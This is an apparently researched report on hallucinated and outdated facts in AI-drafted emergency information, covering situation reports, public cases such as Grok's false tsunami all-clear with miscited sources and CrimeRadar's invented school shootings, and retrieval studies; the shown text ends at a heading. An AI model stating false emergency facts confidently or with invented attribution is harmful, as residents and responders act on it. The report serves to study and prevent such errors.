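# Catching hallucinated and outdated facts in AI-drafted incident information

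## What is AI-drafted incident information, and which of its facts go out of date?

AI-drafted incident information is text about an emergency, such as a wildfire, flood or shooting, that a language model has written and that people will rely on while the emergency lasts. A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting it from its training data and any documents it receives. The text may be a paragraph for a briefing, a list of closed roads or a full report for the agencies involved. The two main kinds of error are hallucinated facts, which no source given to the model supports, and stale facts, which were true when their source appeared but are no longer true when somebody reads the draft, for example because a road has reopened or a shelter has filled up.

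Much of this information passes through an emergency operations center, the place or team where agencies pool information and coordinate their response. While crews at the scene fight the fire or search the river, the center finds them buses, generators and extra people, sorts out which agency does what, and keeps a common account of the situation. A big city may have a permanent room with a desk for every department, but many places have far less. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), a survey of American agencies, more than half of the local agencies had at most one permanent full-time employee, and 56% of the local managers who answered also had other official duties.

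The center's main written product is the situation report, or sitrep, a dated, attributed summary of an incident that responders use to coordinate. A typical sitrep gives the incident's name and location, the hours the report covers, the size of the fire or flooded area, the weather, the number of dead, injured and missing, the evacuation orders in force, the open shelters, the roads and utilities out of service, and the crews at work. Every item has an as-of time, when somebody knew it to be true, which is often earlier than the time on the cover. For example, a report stamped 6 p.m. can easily contain a shelter count from the night before.

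Under the Incident Command System, the structure that American agencies share for running emergencies, planning staff collect and compare incoming reports and write the summary. A public information officer prepares whatever goes to residents and reporters. The incident commander, who is in charge of the response, approves the release, though a center's director often approves the center's own reports. Some agencies add two-person review, which requires a second person to approve information before its release. That person might only read the draft, whereas someone doing an independent check goes to the source and doesn't rely on the draft or the first reviewer's verdict. An office with one employee may have nobody to do either.

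Staff usually use a language model before the approvals start, when somebody has to condense a lot of material into one page. The material may include radio transcripts, text messages, emails from other agencies, dispatch and sensor feeds, and earlier situation reports. Staff may paste it into a chatbot, or they may use a product that searches for documents and passes them to the model before it writes, a step called retrieval.

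Emergency managers want help with incident information. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, asked them which parts of the job took the most resources. The most common answer was situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening well enough to act on it. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," a county official told them. Practitioners told Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, that they wanted a system combining live data feeds, maps and AI for every state and local government. In exercises that Betzsold, Otte and colleagues (2025) ran for the same research programme, practitioners sketched 13 tools they wanted, including a real-time alert generator and an AI agent for public information.

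One expert in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops suggested giving an AI tool the emergency plan and the situation report, then asking it for the day's critical tasks. An outdated line in the situation report could then end up as an instruction to a crew.

### How common it is

Use of language models is scattered and partly unofficial. Greenberg and Anderson spoke with 49 people from 37 organizations between December 2025 and March 2026. Participants mentioned language models more than any other AI tool, for tasks including note taking, information synthesis, translation and incident action planning. Some used a model their organization had approved. Others, or their staff, used personal accounts, and those who did said they entered only public information. Managers worried that less experienced staff would miss the models' errors. The participants had joined a project meant to spread useful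 AI in the field, so they probably know more about AI than most of their colleagues.

The broadest figures are older and come from Argonne's 2025 survey. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) used it to report that 11% of local offices and 11% of state offices had AI in-house. Under a quarter of local offices and 58% of state offices had any form of access. Nearly 24% of local offices and 73% of states responded to the survey, according to the International Association of Emergency Managers (IAEM, 2025), which helped to run it. *National Risk Study 2025* (Haseley, Roy Basu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interviewee from state emergency management: "we're still trying to figure out how to even use AI".

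Access to AI is also a poor measure of its use in drafting. It includes access to software that looks for damage in aerial photographs, and it can leave out an employee who uses a chatbot on a personal phone. Jensen and colleagues catalogued 1,179 AI products that might serve emergency management, 53% of them for disaster response, but did not observe which ones offices were using. The number of situation reports that a model helps to write is therefore unknown.

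### Six kinds of error

Suppose that during a flood, a county road department posts "Route 9 closed at Mill Creek bridge, water over deck" at 2:10 p.m. and reopens the road at 4 p.m. A model drafts a summary from the post and some other documents, and a supervisor reads it at 5 p.m. Each line in this example is wrong in a different way.

| Error | Line in the draft | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
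| Hallucinated | "Routes 9 and 14 are closed." | No document mentions Route 14. |
| Stale | "Route 9 is closed at Mill Creek bridge." | The road reopened an hour ago. |
| Wrong source | "The sheriff reports Route 9 closed." | The road department reported it. |
| Wrong location | "Route 9 is closed at Mill Street." | Mill Street is three miles away. |
| Merged events | "Crews rescued two drivers at the closed bridge." | The rescue happened in last year's flood. |
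| Inferred too far | "Flooding has damaged Mill Creek bridge." | The post mentions water and no damage. |

The categories overlap. Strictly, the misplaced closure and the damaged bridge are also hallucinated, since no source supports them as written. They are still worth separating because a reviewer can find the misplaced closure by checking a map, but finds the damaged bridge by asking how anyone could know about it. The wrong-source line is a failure of attribution, the linking of each statement in a draft to the source it came from, though the closure itself may have been real.

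The stale line is harder to spot than the invented one. A reviewer who doubts Route 14 can search the documents, find nothing and strike it out. The same search on the Mill Creek line finds a genuine post from the right agency, with the right road and bridge. A draft's grounding is the degree to which the supplied sources support its statements, and the Mill Creek line is fully grounded but no longer true. The reviewer may also remember the closure from an earlier briefing, which makes the line feel confirmed. Reviewers are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking and to miss what it got wrong or left out.

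Catching the stale line requires a different check, of whether the road is still closed. The documents in hand may not show this. If they contain no later post, the road may still be closed, or it may have reopened without anyone forwarding the news. Somebody has to ask the road department again. Writing "closed as of 2:10 p.m." would keep the sentence true, but a driver setting out at 5 p.m. would learn little from it.

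### Four facts that keep changing

A road's status can change repeatedly within minutes. A deputy may block a flooded road before the official listing shows the closure, sometimes long before. The road may then reopen in one lane or only to residents, and close again when the rain returns. The source of record, meaning the office or data feed with authority over a fact, is the agency that runs the road. That is the state transportation department for a state highway, and a city or county public works department for most other roads. An ambulance crew relying on outdated information may take a needless detour around a road that has reopened, or drive into water on a road that has closed again.

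A shelter's number of free beds goes out of date faster than its address, which is fairly stable. Shelters also stop taking pets, merge, and close as residents go home. The shelter's operator, often the American Red Cross or a local government, is the source of record, and a desk in the operations center usually gathers the figures. Operators commonly count people overnight, when they are in bed, so an afternoon draft may use a figure from midnight.

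Other relief sites change in a similar way. After the Texas floods of July 2025, the city of Kerrville issued two notices on July 8 with the same title. The press-release version of *Flood relief coordination, volunteer information and community resources* (City of Kerrville, 2025) introduces a list of sites accepting volunteers and donated goods. The public service announcement names the Salvation Army as the city's official partner for volunteers and donated goods. The date line on each notice gives the day but not the hour, so neither a model nor a reviewer could determine from the dates which notice was newer.

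An evacuation zone has a boundary and a status, and officials can change one without the other. They may upgrade a warning to an order, extend the order to the next zone when the wind turns, and later lift it one area at a time. The source of record is the official with the legal power to order people out, who may be a sheriff, mayor or county executive depending on the state, and that office's current map. News stories and social media posts copy the map as it was at one moment. Residents need the zone numbers in any summary, because "Officials have lifted the evacuation" might be true of only four zones out of nine.

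Casualty figures come from several sources. A medical examiner or coroner certifies deaths, hospitals know about the injured, and the police or sheriff usually keep the list of missing people. The death count mostly rises, apart from corrections, as when two agencies have counted the same victim. The missing count can rise or fall, though readers expect it to rise, because it is a list of unresolved reports. It grows as relatives call in and shrinks as investigators find people, alive or dead.

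### The missing count in Kerr County

That fall was steep after floods struck the Texas Hill Country on July 4, 2025. Officials put the number of missing at 161 on July 8. According to The Texas Tribune's *Officials say at least 100 people still missing after July Fourth floods* (2025), they gave no new public figure until July 14, when the estimate was 101. By July 19 it had fallen to three.

Very few of the people removed from the missing list had died. Between July 14 and July 19, the number missing fell by 98, from 101 to 3. The death toll was 132 across six Hill Country counties on July 14, and the governor gave a statewide figure of 135 on July 17. Fortune (2025) reported that the toll in Kerr County held steady at 107 for much of that week. CBS News' *Number missing from devastating Texas floods drops sharply to 3, officials say* quoted the city's explanation that many people first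 reported missing had "been verified as safe and removed from the list". Kerrville police and state investigators had worked through the reports, cutting hundreds of initial names to three confirmed cases, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Kerrville officials confirm 3 people still missing From July 4 flood*. A draft that repeated "101 missing" on July 20 would have had an official source but been wrong by 98 people. It would have been a worse error to conclude from the two counts that searchers had recovered 98 bodies.

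The date on a page might not have helped, because the Texas Tribune's *Number missing from Hill Country floods down to 3* (2025) is dated July 14, five days before officials announced the count in its headline.

A count depends on the area it covers as much as on when it was made. On July 14 the governor said that 97 people were missing from around Kerrville, while the state's emergency management chief gave the 101, which was also correct but covered a wider area. A year later, *One year after the July 4 flood* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that the river had killed 119 people. Anyone comparing that with the earlier 107 for Kerr County would need to check whether the toll had risen or the area was larger before writing that 12 more people had died.

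Kerr County flooded again in July 2026. On July 3, *July 4th deadly Texas floods, one year later* (Evans, 2026) reported that at least two people were still missing from the 2025 disaster. Two weeks later, *Kerr County officials* (Clayton, 2026) reported that nobody was missing after that week's flooding. Both reports would be a good match for a model searching on "Kerr County", "July", "flood" and "missing", and only the year of the flood distinguishes them.

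## What errors have been documented, and how were they caught?

Most of the documented errors reached the public before anyone caught them, and the people who noticed were usually outsiders, such as residents, reporters, or police who knew that nothing had happened. Many of the cases come from consumer services, perhaps only because anyone can read what an app sends out, while an agency's drafts are rarely made public.

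| What was wrong | Publisher | Type of error | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami warning "canceled", Hawaii, July 2025 | Grok, a consumer chatbot | Hallucinated | Users |
| Old wildfire figures, California, July 2025 | Cal Fire, a state agency | Stale | Reporters |
| Active shooter, Colorado, fall 2025 | Nextdoor, a consumer app | Stale | Police |
| Nonexistent football match, England, October 2025 | West Midlands Police, an agency | Hallucinated | Reporters and MPs |
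| Gunfire at two schools, Ohio and Missouri, December 2025 and April 2026 | CrimeRadar, a consumer app | Hallucinated | Police and users |
| Exercise reported as a real fire, Colorado, January 2026 | Probably CrimeRadar | Inferred too far | A man or woman in the building |
| Nonexistent towns, Idaho, January 2026 | National Weather Service, an agency | Hallucinated | Reporters |
| Hurricane wind graphic, Alabama, October 2026 | A county emergency manager | Probably hallucinated | A meteorologist |

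### A false all-clear in Hawaii

After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast on July 29, 2025, Hawaii came under a tsunami warning at 2:43 p.m. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu downgraded the warning to an advisory after 10:30 p.m.

Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, repeatedly told users that the tsunami warning had been canceled. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, one post claimed that the center had canceled the warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves" and described Hawaii as safe. The warning was 40 minutes old at that time, and the waves did not arrive until the evening. The claim was hallucinated rather than outdated, because it had never been true. Grok also cited sources for it incorrectly.

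Four minutes later, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings covered Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Anyone who tested it with a single question then would have found no error.

Grok replies automatically when someone tags it in a post, so nobody checked its answer against the center's current bulletin before it appeared. X users noticed the errors, and one posted several screenshots of them. Grok replied to one complaint, "We'll improve accuracy." X did not respond to questions from SFGATE, the news site that reported the story.

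Users also complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google often places above its search results. One critic had triggered a summary by adding "+ai" to the search, so we can't tell from that complaint how many people saw the wrong text in an ordinary search. A Google spokesperson replied that Search updates automatically as new information appears, and that people searching for the tsunami now saw a dedicated alert.

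Grok also made errors about the December 2025 shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, in which 15 people died. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reported that Grok misidentified someone who had saved lives and falsely claimed that a victim had staged his injuries. Researchers pointed out the errors two days after the attack. Errors like these can be harder to check than the tsunami claim, because the tsunami center publishes its warnings, but there may be no official account of who did what in the first hours after a shooting.

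### Alerts made from emergency radio

CrimeRadar monitors public police and fire radio. Its software transcribes the audio, summarizes the transcript and puts the summary on a map, with a link to the recording. An error in the transcript can make the summary false, even if the summary matches the transcript perfectly.

On December 9, 2025, a kindergartner accidentally set off a fire alarm at an elementary school in Streetsboro, Ohio, and CrimeRadar posted that someone had fired guns there. According to News 5 Cleveland's *CrimeRadar admits report of shots fired at Streetsboro elementary school*, the company said its software had transcribed "fire alarm" as "firearm". The software also produced a second post from another call about the same event, which mentioned only a fire alarm, and published both without reconciling them. The town's police chief put the word "fake" over the false post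 in large red letters and shared it on Facebook. The next day, after a user flagged the original, CrimeRadar's software deleted it.

The company said it had improved its audio processing. Four months later, on April 10, 2026, the app falsely reported a shooting at Mount Vernon Elementary School in Missouri. The county sheriff published the company's account (DeLay, 2026, *Statement from CrimeRadar regarding false report at Mt. Vernon Elementary School*). This time the software had transcribed "show me out at", which officers say to log their arrival somewhere, as "shooting at". Some residents doubted the alert, listened to the linked recording and checked with officials. The recording helped them catch the error, but only after the alert had frightened parents and teachers. CrimeRadar apologized and said it had strengthened its verification for incidents involving schools and firearms.

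On January 30, 2026, firefighters in Frederick, Colorado, simulated a building fire as a training exercise, and residents received an alert about a "commercial blaze" downtown. Comparing the alert with the radio audio might only have confirmed it, because the radio traffic did describe a fire. The missing check was a call to the fire district. Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* reports that a Facebook commenter corrected the alert, writing from an office in the building that "there is nothing going on."

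The district couldn't confirm which app had sent the alert, though CrimeRadar had a post about a fire in downtown Frederick. It decided that in future it would use a radio channel the public can't hear. Police in Waco, Texas, had a similar experience that July, when an alert about an officer shooting turned out to describe a training exercise (Leh, 2026, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*).

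In Boulder, Colorado, dispatchers use "fire rider" for a firefighter who travels in an ambulance to care for a patient. CrimeRadar apparently mistook the phrase for "firefighter" and reported that a firefighter had gone to the hospital after a medical emergency. It added that the firefighter's condition "was not disclosed," which made the summary sound carefully reported. The city's fire department knew that none of its firefighters had been hurt. Jamie Barker, its spokesperson, also warned that even a correct transcript may be misleading, because dispatchers relay what callers tell them before any crew reaches the scene.

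The CrimeRadar app falsely reported that a teenager had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri. The report gave the wrong location and seems to have merged several events. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* reported that the app attributed the shooting to dispatches from three counties, none in the Columbia police's jurisdiction. The app also mentioned a "Genevieve County", but Missouri only has a Ste. Genevieve County. Software could have caught both problems with a list of the state's counties and a map. Instead, the police chief issued a warning that night.

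Citizen, another crime-alert app, sent users initial alerts written by AI before staff had reviewed them, according to three sources in 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*. Staff then added context or removed private details such as names and license plates. In one case the AI turned "motor vehicle accident" into "murder vehicle accident". Some of the sources connected the company's recent layoffs of more than a dozen unionized employees to its use of AI.

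### The old post in Boulder

The clearest example of outdated information among the consumer alerts came from Nextdoor, a neighborhood app, in the fall of 2025. Samdesk, an AI-powered service that supplies alerts to Nextdoor, had picked up an old online post, and the resulting alert reported an active shooter at a federal facility in Boulder. Somebody shared a screenshot on Reddit, worried residents called the dispatch center, and police hurried to find out whether anything was happening.

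The alert went out without a check of the post's age. In an explanation Firehouse published, police spokesperson Dionne Waugh left open whether the post had described a real shooter when it was written. If it hadn't, the alert was wrong from the start, not just outdated.

Boulder has had real attacks, including a mass shooting at a supermarket in 2021, so residents had good reason to take the alert seriously. After the alert, Nextdoor worked with the Boulder and Longmont police, added further verification for alerts about events such as mass shootings and wildfires, and gave local agencies access to a map where they can flag or correct errors.

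### A wildfire chatbot with old figures

California's fire agency, Cal Fire, gave out outdated facts through its own chatbot. The state launched "Ask CAL FIRE" on May 9, 2025, promising "near-real-time emergency information" (Governor of California, *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages*, 2025). The chatbot generates its answers from Cal Fire's website and the agency's site on preparing for fires.

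Two months later CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, tested Cal Fire's chatbot. It failed to accurately describe how contained a given fire was, and it couldn't tell users about evacuation orders, according to Route Fifty's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). KFI AM 640's *Cal Fire's AI Chatbot Struggles With Accurate Info* (2025) cites the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County as an example of the chatbot's outdated information. Leaving out evacuation orders is safer than repeating an old evacuation zone if the chatbot sends the user to the current map.

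The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) notes that the chatbot answered accurately when CalMatters asked which fires were active. But small changes in wording could change an answer. Only the question "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" produced a specific list of items to pack.

Containment changes as crews secure more of a fire's edge, so a containment figure can be out of date by the next shift. R Street Institute's *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* argued that Cal Fire needed a real-time link between its field operations and its public website. Thorough testing before launch would probably have exposed the outdated figures. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies government use of AI, told CalMatters that evaluation "is not an afterthought". Cal Fire planned to host the chatbot until at least 2027.

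### Two weather graphics

In January 2026 the US National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map showed that "Orangeotild" had a 10% chance of high winds and that "Whata Bod" would miss the stronger gusts, but neither place exists. According to Mellen's *'Whata Bod'*, the agency said the office had used AI to draw the base map. The wind figures may have been right, but residents couldn't tell which real towns they applied to.

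Comparing the map with an atlas would have revealed the error. A post with the map of Saturday's forecast stayed up until Monday, when the office deleted it, the same day The Washington Post asked about it. The agency said that it had corrected the error quickly, and that it rarely used AI in its public material but did not ban it. The previous November, its office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a forecast with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, though the agency did not confirm that AI had made that one.

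Ordinary readers were much less likely to spot the error in a graphic from Hurricane Isaias. In October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama used a chatbot to make a graphic showing where the storm might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind. The manager wanted local organizations to focus on the risk to the county. The graphic served that purpose but was meteorologically inaccurate, according to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026). Probably no forecast supported the wind zone, which would make it a hallucination.

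A weather forecaster could have checked the graphic before the manager published it. Instead, after the hurricane had made landfall, a meteorologist phoned Laura Myers, who directs a public safety center at the University of Alabama, and Myers told Bittle. By then the graphic could already have influenced people's preparations.

Generative AI is off limits to staff at most emergency management agencies, according to Bittle, though most experts, including Myers, believe that it is already in wide use. An employee who isn't supposed to be using a chatbot has a reason not to ask a colleague to check its output.

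### The football match that never happened

The most thoroughly investigated case involved planning for an event rather than a live incident. Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, England, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on November 6, 2025. West Midlands Police advised the city's Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, police and other bodies consider the safety of public events. On October 16 the group advised that no Maccabi fans should attend.

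After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out in writing the information behind their advice. The police supplied a report for another meeting on October 24. It described a match against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but that match never took place. Somebody in the force had got it from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web.

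The chief inspector of constabulary, who inspects police forces in England and Wales, listed eight inaccuracies in the report in a letter to the government, Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. He tied only the invented match to Copilot, but some of the others resemble errors that a language model might make. For example, the report stated that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a different match, in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the 5,000 a "professional assumption". People can evidently merge two events without software, so the type of error isn't enough to tell whether a person or a language model made it.

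In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs on the Home Affairs Committee later wrote that confidential evidence also traced some of the key claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query. They concluded that a police letter of October 10 contained information from an AI search. There is no sign that the invented match influenced the group's decision, because it appeared in writing eight days afterward, but the letter had reached the chair six days before the decision. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies at the October 16 meeting, although the commanders would have had them in mind.

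Several people had a chance to stop the report. A senior commander prepared it, with approval from the top of the force. But some of its contents never passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the operation's head of intelligence did not help prepare it. The use of Copilot was unauthorized, and staff did not initially tell the chief constable about it, so he had no particular reason to look for an invented match. The Home Affairs Committee criticized the advisory group for failing to challenge the police, given that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

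The Sunday Times independently checked details in the report with the Dutch police. It published its doubts on November 23, more than two weeks after the match. It took longer to find out where the West Ham line had come from. On December 1 Guildford told MPs that it was the result of "social media scraping". On January 6 he told them that the force didn't use AI and that the line came from a Google search, although staff had by then disclosed the use of Copilot within the force. He corrected his evidence in a letter on January 12.

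Guildford has since retired, and his acting successor paused the use of Copilot across the force, as The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination* reported. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police complaints watchdog, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC said its notices would not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

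OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, wrongly presents the false report as the cause of the ban. The group had already recommended the ban when the police wrote the report. The report may have helped keep the ban in place, since the group reviewed its recommendation on October 24.

### Errors that never become cases

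These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate because they don't include the correct outputs. The nearest thing to a total comes from Longmont, Colorado, where CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports on one Wednesday in February 2026. One described an apartment fire, although the linked audio gave no location and the city had received no report of such a fire. Firehouse described several others as accurate, including one about a fire beside a highway, but did not say how many of the 60 were accurate. Estimating a rate requires a test that scores every output, including those nobody complains about.

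Outsiders can't always tell whether AI was involved. In December 2026 the police chief in Delmont, Pennsylvania, warned residents about alerts in Life360, a location-sharing app, for robberies, assaults and shootings that never happened. He didn't know how or why the app was producing them, according to WPXI's *Delmont residents report getting fake crime alerts in Life360 app, police say* (2026). The cause could be a language model, a faulty data feed or something else.

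Public cases probably also overrepresent false alarms, because people near a supposed fire or shooting can often see for themselves that nothing is wrong. A driver who detours around a road that reopened an hour ago may never find out, and has little reason to call a reporter. So the small number of stale facts among the cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare.

None of the cases involves a situation report from an emergency operations center during a live incident. Most of the drafting and correction of those reports happens out of public view. If a supervisor notices an invented road closure and deletes it before release, residents and reporters never learn of it. The errors that became public had all escaped review or never received any, so we can't use them to estimate how often review before release succeeds.

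## How does an outdated fact get into a new summary?

Outdated facts cause trouble because information about their age is lost somewhere between the observer and the reader. For example, Route 9 reopens at 4 p.m., but a model writing a summary at 4:50 p.m. still lists it as closed.

### The times attached to a fact

A fact in a summary has at least five times attached to it.

| Time | Route 9 |
|---|---|
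| When it became true | 1:30 p.m.: water covers the bridge |
| When somebody observed it | 1:50 p.m.: a road crew sees the water |
| When somebody published it | 2:10 p.m.: the department posts the closure |
| When software collected it | 2:30 p.m.: the drafting tool copies the post |
| When somebody read it | 5:00 p.m.: a supervisor reads the summary |

The closure's as-of time is 1:50 p.m., so the information is three hours and ten minutes old when the supervisor reads it. It would seem 20 minutes newer if counted from the post, and 40 minutes newer if counted from the stored copy. The summary probably shows only 4:50 p.m., when the model wrote it, which makes the closure look ten minutes old.

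Some agencies record several of these times. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs React to Industrial Spatio-Temporal Data?*, collected 99,869 records of incidents on Vienna's public transport, with separate fields for when the service center received the report, when the disruption began and when it ended. In one record from November 2023, the center heard about a police operation at a subway station at 12:26:12, and the disruption began 90 seconds later. The end field is blank because nobody knew yet when trains would run again. A copy of the record made then would still have a blank end field a week later.

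### Late updates and stored copies

The first delay is often at the source of record. Suppose the road department reopens Route 9 at 4 p.m. but is busy with other roads and leaves the closure on its page until 4:40. Anyone who checks the page at 4:30, with or without AI, will read that the road is still closed.

Stored copies add a second delay. Drafting tools often search a collection of saved documents instead of visiting each agency's page. If the tool copied the page at 2:30 and won't copy it again until 5:30, the 4:50 summary won't include the correction the department made at 4:40.

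By then the closure may also have spread to a news story, a neighborhood page and the 3 p.m. situation report. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that outdated facts accumulate across sources, particularly where search engines cache pages and pass them on. Correcting the original leaves those copies unchanged. A copy may have a newer date than the original, and software that relies on the copy's date will treat the fact as current. Sometimes nobody checks a date at all, as with the old post behind Nextdoor's false active-shooter alert.

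### Why retrieval finds the older version

Retrieval software usually ranks documents by how closely their wording or meaning matches a question. The ranking doesn't account for time unless someone adds it. For the question "Which roads are closed?", the post "Route 9 closed at Mill Creek bridge, water over deck" is an excellent match. The summary should use a text message sent at 4:05 p.m., "Mill Creek bridge passable, one lane", but that message is a poorer match because it contains neither "Route 9" nor "closed".

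To measure how often search returns old versions, Ouyang and colleagues compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, found facts that had changed and generated questions about them. They built a search engine that held both current and historical articles. When it ranked documents without accounting for time, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When they lowered the scores of older documents, outdated ones appeared for only 50% of questions, but current ones also appeared for fewer, 70%.

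Many systems pass the first results to a re-ranker, a second model that puts them in a better order. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on 7,316 questions about the latest state of something, such as who coaches a football team. Each question came with one right passage and 50 wrong ones. The re-rankers often put obsolete passages above the right one, even though every passage had its date attached. Among the wrong passages ranked above the right one, 84% to 98% were obsolete, and the rest were current but didn't contain the answer. The design of the test may explain part of this high share, if most of the 50 wrong passages were obsolete.

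One re-ranker, based on GPT-4o, put the passage with the current fact in the top five 99% of the time. Its average score was almost exactly the score for always ranking that passage second. A drafting model given those five passages would usually receive the current fact below an obsolete one.

A simple remedy is to give newer documents extra points. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, used this formula:

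score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

The second part halves every 14 days. On a collection of software vulnerability descriptions, ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant item in the top ten. A recency rule of this kind raised the success rate to 0.60. On a set of login records, the rule scored 1.00 after tuning but zero with the default weight.

Those defaults would barely help with Route 9. A three-hour-old notice keeps 99.4% of its recency points, so a new reopening notice gains an advantage of about 0.002, which a tiny difference in wording could cancel out. Grofsky recommends a shorter half-life for breaking news.

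Favoring new documents can also hide older ones that are still accurate. An and colleagues tested TempRALM, a method that combines similarity with recency. It raised the ranking score for changing facts from 62 to 78 out of 100, but lowered the score for stable facts from 61 to 40. An incident summary needs both kinds of fact, such as a road's status this afternoon and a shelter's address from a page last edited in spring. An and colleagues avoided this trade-off with one re-ranker by rewording its instructions, reaching 78 on changing facts with no loss on stable ones.

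Successive situation reports are especially hard to tell apart because most of their text stays the same. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service, where an amendment may change only one clause. The software distinguishes the time a document entered the collection from the period when a clause applies, then favors clauses that were in force at the time the question is about. This improved a standard ranking score by up to 28.6% on a synthetic test set of 12,000 questions.

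Rules often include the dates they take effect and expire, but road closure notices rarely give an end date, so software would have less information for judging whether a notice is outdated. Re-ranking also can't recover a reopening notice that the first search missed.

### When the date line gets cut off

Before retrieval, software usually splits long documents into short passages. If the 3 p.m. situation report has its date on the cover and its road list on page three, the passage that reads "Route 9: closed at Mill Creek bridge" will contain no date. Software can attach the report's date and time to every passage, but this passage would then show 3 p.m., the time of the report, rather than 1:50, when the crew saw the water.

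Text could lose its qualifiers this way long before agencies had language models. During wildfires in October 2020, officials in Boulder County, Colorado, sent an evacuation order over NOAA Weather Radio, the federal network for emergency broadcasts, because fires can cut power and phone lines. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, relayed the order to its users. According to Boulder ODM's *Issue With NOAA Weather Radio Alert*, a notice from the local disaster management office, Alexa took in only a small part of the message. It gave an area and told people to evacuate.

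The alert was due to repeat for four hours, and the National Weather Service wasn't sure that anyone could stop it. A person who heard it in the third hour couldn't have told from its wording when officials had issued the order or which neighborhoods it covered. 9NEWS, a Denver television station, reported that people in Longmont received notices through Alexa, AccuWeather and other services telling them to evacuate immediately. According to the station, the emergency office explained that a code in those outside systems covered all of Boulder instead of the evacuation area.

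By contrast, the county's current alerts include the date, time, severity, required action, location, hazard and expected duration, with a link to a map, according to Boulder ODM's *How to Stay Informed* (2026). A relay service that keeps only the action and a place name discards most of that. Alerts can also lose detail without a relay error like Alexa's. *Summit County details accidental fire evacuation alert* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in August 2026, thousands of residents of Summit County, Utah, received a fire evacuation message by mistake, and that it was less specific than the one the county had drafted.

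### When both versions reach the model

If retrieval finds both the closure and the message that the bridge is passable, the model can use the newer one, use the older one, report both with their times, or blend them. "Route 9 is closed at Mill Creek bridge except for one lane, with water over the deck" combines a lane that opened at 4 p.m. with water that had gone by then, even though it sounds careful.

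Ouyang and colleagues tested how much an old version affects models' answers at this stage. They gave models three passages, one of which always contained the current answer. In one condition, the other two were distractors, which covered a similar subject but didn't answer the question. In the other, an outdated version replaced one distractor. The researchers included the current date and each document's modification date in the prompt, and told the models to prioritize the newest information.

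| Model | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong, without outdated passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases the models expressed uncertainty. They did this much less often when search had found only an outdated passage than when it had found nothing useful, and often gave a confident wrong answer instead.

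The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect differed between models. Putting the newest passage first raised the largest model's correct answers from 81% to 88% but lowered Qwen's from 54% to 41%. An agency that changes models therefore can't assume that the order it used before will still work. All three models date from 2024, and current ones probably make fewer of these errors.

In *DisastQA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on 20 newer models, using 3,000 questions they wrote about eight types of disaster. Each model answered under three conditions: with no documents, with the right passage, and with the right passage mixed with four distractors. On the 2,000 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 93% with no documents, 99.7% with the right passage and 97% with the mixture. Qwen-3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 75%, 88% and 83%.

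For 200 open-ended questions, annotators counted how many of the essential facts each answer included. GPT-5.2's score fell only about one percentage point when the distractors were present. Gemma-7B's fell from 90% to 70%, below the 73% it scored with no documents at all. Even GPT-5.2's answers sometimes got the general story right but left out figures such as casualty counts.

These results probably understate the danger from old situation reports, because the distractors were irrelevant rather than outdated. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, increasing the number of distractors from two to six barely affected the largest model, whereas a single outdated passage more than tripled its wrong answers. A passage about another flood is fairly easy to set aside, but yesterday's report on the same bridge addresses the question being asked, and its answer may be out of date.

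### Why the older version can win

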